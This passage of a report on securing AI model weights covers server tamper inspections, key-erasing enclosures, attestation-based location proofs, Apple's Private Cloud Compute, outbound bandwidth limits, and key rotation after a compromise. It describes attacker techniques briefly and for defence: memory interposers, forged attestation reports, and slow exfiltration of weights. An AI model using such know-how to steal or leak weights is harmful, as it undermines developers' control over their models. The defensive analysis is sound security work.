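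Regular inspections can find tampering that the guards missed. If opening and checking a server takes 15 minutes, a hall with 1,000 servers needs 250 hours per round. Four rounds a year take 1,000 hours, or about half of one technician's working time. The interval between rounds should be shorter than the time the operator keeps its camera footage. Otherwise, the footage showing who installed a malicious board may be deleted before an inspection finds the board.

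The receiving team needs to inspect a new server before it first receives a key, since attackers can add an interposer or swap a memory module during shipping. The team can compare the server with images the manufacturer took at the factory. This can reveal an added board, but it is poor at finding changes inside a chip, and it misses any tampering that happened before the manufacturer took the images.

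Software can look for interposers each time the server starts. A speed test could reveal an interposer that slows the memory down, but not DDRop. DDRop makes a write command look corrupted, so the memory module discards it, and then suppresses the module's error signal. Start-up firmware could test for this by sending a bad command and checking that the error signal arrives. But the attacker can leave the interposer inactive until the test is over, and DDRop's attacker controls the start-up firmware anyway.

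An unexplained shutdown is a more useful warning. Anyone changing a server's memory modules or fitting an interposer normally has to switch the server off, which stops the model. The developer can notice this without relying on the host. The key release service could then withhold the weight key until two people have inspected the inside of the server, unless a maintenance record explains the shutdown. This rule reduces availability, and an attacker can still fit an interposer during a scheduled repair.

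Chip makers can remove the slots by soldering the memory to the board. An attacker then has to detach a chip and fit something underneath it, which takes skill and time. Attacking memory inside the processor's package, like a GPU's HBM, requires a chip laboratory. But operators want to replace faulty memory without throwing away the processor, and a package has limited space. Nvidia's Grace processor has soldered memory, but its successor, Vera, has detachable modules, so the industry isn't necessarily moving towards the safer option.

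An enclosure that erases keys when someone opens it can also protect a machine that an attacker has taken away. A typical design wraps the hardware in a mesh of fine wires. Cutting a wire changes the mesh's electrical resistance, which triggers a battery-powered circuit to erase the keys. FIPS 140-3 requires similar protection for HSMs at its highest security level. In an AI server, the circuit should erase the attestation and session keys and cut the power, so that the weights in memory are lost too.

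A server is harder to enclose than an HSM. It gives off kilowatts of heat, so pipes and cables have to pass through the mesh, and technicians need to replace parts. False alarms also create work, because staff have to inspect the server and register it again after each one. If each server has one false alarm every 100 years, an operator with 10,000 servers has about two a week.

| Defence | Adversary it can stop | Main cost | What it leaves open |
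|---|---|---|---|
| Custody and surveillance | Visitor | Staff, every day | The operator itself, or a state that can give it orders |
| Inspection on delivery | Someone tampering in transit | Skilled time for each server | Later visits and changes inside chips |
| Checks at start-up | Visitor with a crude interposer | Small | Boards that run at full speed and stay inactive during the check |
| Memory in the package | Visitor, and a keeper without a laboratory | Repairs and memory capacity | A chip laboratory |
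| Enclosure that erases keys | Visitor or keeper | Cooling, repairs and false alarms | A laboratory with spare machines to practise on |

### Accepting only known machines

The release service can also refuse any processor that isn't on a list of those the developer has registered at known sites. A report forged with a stolen certification key, as in TEE.fail, still carries the identity of the server the key came from, so a key taken from a second-hand server would be useless. TEE.fail reports that several blockchain services are adopting such lists, or less restrictive checks that the hardware is in a secure cloud.

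Each Intel processor has a platform provisioning ID (PPID), which links a TDX report to one machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests that cloud providers could use it to show that a TEE is in their cloud. But the ID changes when a provider moves a running virtual machine to another server (live migration), so whoever checked the first server has to learn of the move or keep requesting new reports.

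A developer that owns its servers can build the list itself by reading each server's ID while the server is in a known room. A customer who rents servers needs the provider's help. Google has a public registry of its confidential-computing hosts, where anyone can look up a PPID with a single web request. Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company, has built this check into its verification software but says it would prefer a method that works for every provider.

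Intel has proposed one, called Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). When a provider installs a server, the server generates a platform instance identity, which the provider can later reset. The provider signs a statement that this identity belongs to its fleet. The hardware includes the identity in every attestation report, so the release service can compare the report with the statement and check the provider's signature. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts these identities.

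*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the format, which is still a draft. It has no built-in way to revoke a statement, so the expiry date is the main protection against an outdated one. Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and suggest, for example, issuing new statements whenever Intel renews platform certificates after a security update. A five-year statement also needs a signature that will stay secure for all five years. A statement issued in January 2027 would still be valid in January 2032, after the American deadlines for quantum-resistant signatures.

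*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a more thorough scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It adds a second root of trust that belongs to the infrastructure owner, such as the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. The TPM and the confidential virtual machine record some of the same measurements, and the virtual machine's report contains a hash of the TPM's attestation key. A report from one machine therefore doesn't match a TPM in another.

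DCEA also times the replies to catch an attacker who forwards challenges to a genuine machine far away. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so forwarding a challenge to a machine 1,000 kilometres away and getting the reply back adds at least 10 milliseconds. A machine in the next street would add only a few microseconds, too little to distinguish from normal variation.

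Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) compare the two schemes in *Mind the Gap*. POE is simpler and easier to integrate, but only DCEA checks the hypervisor. They think POE may be enough when one company runs the whole data centre or contracts bind the companies involved, and see more need for DCEA when strangers supply the machines. Both researchers have ties to Flashbots, which developed DCEA, but their conclusion seems fair. A developer that rents from one large provider could start with POE and a short expiry date. Checking the hypervisor would still be worthwhile, since TEE.fail and DDRop both rely on modified host software.

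An alliance that is also called Proof of Cloud keeps a registry of machines that its members have checked. zkVerify (2025), which works with the alliance, describes a session in which participants ran prepared scripts, sent random challenges to the machines and compared hashes of the results. zkVerify said a sixth machine would follow in the coming weeks, so the registry was far smaller than a cloud provider's inventory.

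### What a location proof leaves to trust

According to Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, these schemes prove that the hardware belonged to a named operator's inventory at a particular time. They don't show that nobody has opened the server since, or even that it is still in the building. A dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine, and it would keep passing until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its records. With Intel's default, that could take up to five years.

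A developer can narrow this gap by accepting key requests only through a gateway at the registered site, so that a machine elsewhere can't request the key directly over the internet. But an operator that controls the gateway could forward that machine's requests.

The customer is therefore trusting the cloud provider again. *Proof of Cloud* defends this trust by arguing that a provider would damage its reputation if it attacked a customer's server. The argument is fairly strong for a large company acting in its own interest, because it could lose many customers after one proven theft.

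It is weaker for a single technician, who doesn't bear the company's losses and might accept a large bribe. The company also loses its reputation only if somebody discovers the theft, and a technician can remove an interposer afterwards. A government can override the provider's commercial interests and may forbid the provider to tell anyone. A location proof therefore protects well against strangers with stolen attestation keys, but a developer shouldn't rely on it against the government of the country where the data centre is located.

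### How Apple protects its servers

Apple has published an unusually detailed account of how it physically protects Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that runs its larger language models for users of its phones and computers. The threat model in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server, the kind of attacker that Intel and AMD exclude.

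Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it further by comparing data from independent sources, while an outside observer watches the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret inside the server's security processor. Users' devices won't send data to a server without a valid certificate, so the certificates serve as a list of approved machines. A buyer of a similar design should ask whether the tamper switch erases keys or only raises an alarm.

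Apple (2026) also released an outside auditor's opinion on this process for the year to April 2026. Apple must have people from three separate teams take part before it issues certificates. A single session may cover thousands of servers, each of which must pass five checks. Offline HSMs sign the certificates, and the teams confirm that the HSMs haven't issued any outside these sessions. The auditor concluded that Apple's controls were effective but restricts who may rely on the opinion.

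The auditor did not test physical security controls at the data centres, where someone would fit an interposer. Apple relies on three companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, for that security and reviews their own audit reports once a year. It expects them to withdraw a former employee's access within 24 hours and to keep camera footage for 90 days. An inspection every three months would therefore barely be frequent enough to identify a culprit from the footage.

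PCC's last defence protects users but would do little to protect model weights. Each device encrypts its request for only a few servers, and Apple hides the user's identity from the system that chooses them. An attacker who breaks into one server can therefore read only a small share of requests and can't target a particular person. But if that server holds a complete model, the attacker gets all the weights. A developer who copies Apple's design to protect a model should focus more on the sealed servers and the certificates than on how it spreads requests.

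In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX, Google's Titan security chips and Nvidia GPUs (Blackwell, according to Nvidia). Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak user data, software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen Intel certification key should not be enough to impersonate such a part.

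Apple supplements confidential computing there by also verifying the host's software and holding attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside inputs. These measures make it harder to add a false server or modify a host, but protection against an insider who tampers with a server already on the ledger depends more on Google's physical security. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so a later audit would be better evidence than the announcement.

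### Accelerators built to resist tampering

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious proposal to build physical protection into the accelerator. Its open-source design, flexHEG, has two main parts: a guarantee processor that monitors accelerator use, and a secure enclosure that protects the processor and accelerator from tampering. The design has purposes beyond guarding weights. For instance, countries could verify that a rival's training runs respect an agreed limit without seeing the model or the data.

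The same enclosure could protect weights, but tamper evidence would not be enough. It may be enough for an agreement between countries, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can report a violation. With weights, a broken seal shows only that they may have been stolen, so the enclosure has to erase the keys and cut the power before the attacker reaches them.

FlexHEG is still a proposal. The technical report *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a tamper-evident enclosure first among its projects for future work, followed by a trustworthy guarantee processor. It also discusses repurposing the network interface controller, which might allow an earlier version without a completely new accelerator. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the policy research group IFP, also describes the enclosure and the processor as mechanisms that chip makers would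 have to add.

Even a finished enclosure would have limits, because physical defences have trouble with an adversary who has unlimited time to study the hardware, according to a talk description from the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025). Developers can't order a flexHEG accelerator today, so anyone deploying a model has to rely on guarded buildings, lists of approved machines and limits on what leaves the network.

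### Limiting outbound traffic

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The time it takes to leave a site depends on the rate that the outbound connection allows:

| Outbound limit | Time to send one terabyte | Time to send the first 50 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 67 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 11 hours |

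The last column matters because a slow leak still succeeds if nobody notices it. An alarm that goes off after 50 gigabytes of unexplained traffic leaves about 95% of the model unsent. Staff would have days to stop the rest at 10 megabits per second, but no real chance to react at 10 gigabits per second. Thieves can shorten the transfer by storing each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per parameter instead of one cuts the nine days to less than five, and the copy may still work nearly as well.

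The limit has to allow the site's normal traffic. The server described earlier sends about 10 kilobytes of answers per second, so a site with 1,000 of them needs 80 megabits per second. A thief who could use all that capacity would need only about 28 hours to copy the weights. The developer should also cap each server or small group of servers separately, using a device that the server's administrator can't reconfigure. Models that produce images or video need much looser limits.

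Loading a new model is easier to accommodate because the weights travel into the site, not out. Backups and training runs spread over several sites are harder because they need fast outbound connections. A developer can send this traffic over separate links that accept only encrypted files and lead only to its own sites.

Some AI companies use these limits. When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced preliminary controls on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. It didn't say what rate the controls allow, so outsiders can't tell whether a theft would take hours or months.

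A bandwidth limit does not stop someone from stealing the machine or its drives, so the defence also includes keeping custody of discarded and failed drives.

### Recovering from a stolen key

Suppose technicians open a server on 1 October and find an interposer. The last clean inspection was on 1 July, so the attacker may have had three months. The developer has to assume the worst about that period:

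1. **Revoke the device.** The developer removes the processor and its GPUs from the approved list and asks the provider to withdraw any ownership endorsement. Intel's certificate service, described in Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*, also distributes revocation lists, but the developer shouldn't wait for a new one.
2. **Stop the server.** Revocation only blocks future requests, and the server already has the weights. Staff should also inspect the other servers that the same people could reach.
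3. **Find the exposed keys.** The release service's log shows which weight keys it has sent to this machine's identity since 1 July. Some of those releases may have gone to another computer with a forged report, so an unfamiliar network address is a useful clue.
4. **Rotate the weight key.** The developer creates a new key and re-encrypts the weights with it inside a server that has passed inspection.
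5. **Find and destroy the old copies.** These include backups, test systems and files left on drives, because the stolen key still opens all of them.

Re-encryption is quick. At the highest AES speed that Asad and Grunseid measured, one processor core could decrypt and re-encrypt a terabyte in about two and a half minutes, if the storage were fast enough. Distributing the new file can take much longer. A site limited to 10 megabits per second would need nine days to send it to another site, so it is better for each site to re-encrypt its own copy.

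Key rotation does not always replace the key that was stolen. Many systems encrypt the weight key under a master key in an HSM, and a key service may rotate only the master key, leaving the weight key and the large encrypted file unchanged. This helps if the master key was at risk, but if a thief has the weight key, the developer has to re-encrypt the file under a new one.

Finding the old copies is usually the hardest step. The developer has to work out who could have copied an encrypted file during the three months. Storage logs and outbound traffic records can help. If the attacker worked for the cloud provider, the developer should assume the attacker has the file as well as the key, because the provider stores the files and can copy them without leaving a trace in the developer's logs.

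Rotating keys can't recall weights that a thief has already decrypted or change the key on an encrypted copy the thief has kept. Regular rotation is also less useful for a model than for most data. In a customer database, a new key protects the records added afterwards, but a re-encrypted model contains the same weights as before. New keys protect only future models and copies that nobody has stolen yet. If the next model is a small update of the stolen one, the thief already has most of the new model.

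### Separate keys for each site and shard

Developers can limit the damage in advance by using many weight keys. They don't have to store them all, because the release service can derive each one from a master key M inside an HSM:

key = HMAC(M, site ‖ model version ‖ shard number)

With five sites and the 200 shards of the earlier example, this gives 1,000 different keys. Someone who steals one of them can't calculate M or any of the others. The service must send servers only the keys they need and never M itself. The table shows what a thief could decrypt with the keys from one server, if each site holds one copy of the model:

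| Arrangement | Keys on the server | Files they open |
|---|---|---|
| One weight key for everything | 1 | All five copies, 5 terabytes |
| One key per site | 1 | One copy, 1 terabyte |
| Separate keys per site and shard, with each model split over four servers | 50 | A quarter of one copy, 250 gigabytes |

Giving each site its own key stops a thief from using a key stolen from one site to decrypt a badly guarded backup from another. It also narrows down where a leak happened, and the developer has to re-encrypt only one copy. It doesn't help against someone who takes both the key and the file from the same site, because every site still has the whole model.

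Separate keys per shard can protect part of the model even then, but only if no server runs all of it. The eight-GPU server from earlier sections holds the complete model, so it needs all 200 keys for its site, and a thief who controls it gets everything. If the developer splits the model over four servers, a thief who breaks into one gets only a quarter of the weights, which isn't enough to run the model. The split adds network traffic and slows the model down. It also helps only if the four servers have different administrators or are in separately guarded rooms, since otherwise someone who can get into one can probably get into the other three.
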